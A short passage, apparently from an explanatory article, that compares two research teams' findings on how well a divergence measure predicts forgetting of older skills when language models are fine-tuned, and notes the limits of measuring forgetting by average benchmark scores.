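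The two teams disagree about how well the divergence predicts forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the link does not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages older skills, and that they did not test the largest models. A high divergence is still a reason to test older abilities. But both teams measured forgetting by average benchmark scores, so a low divergence is weak evidence that no rare behavior has changed.
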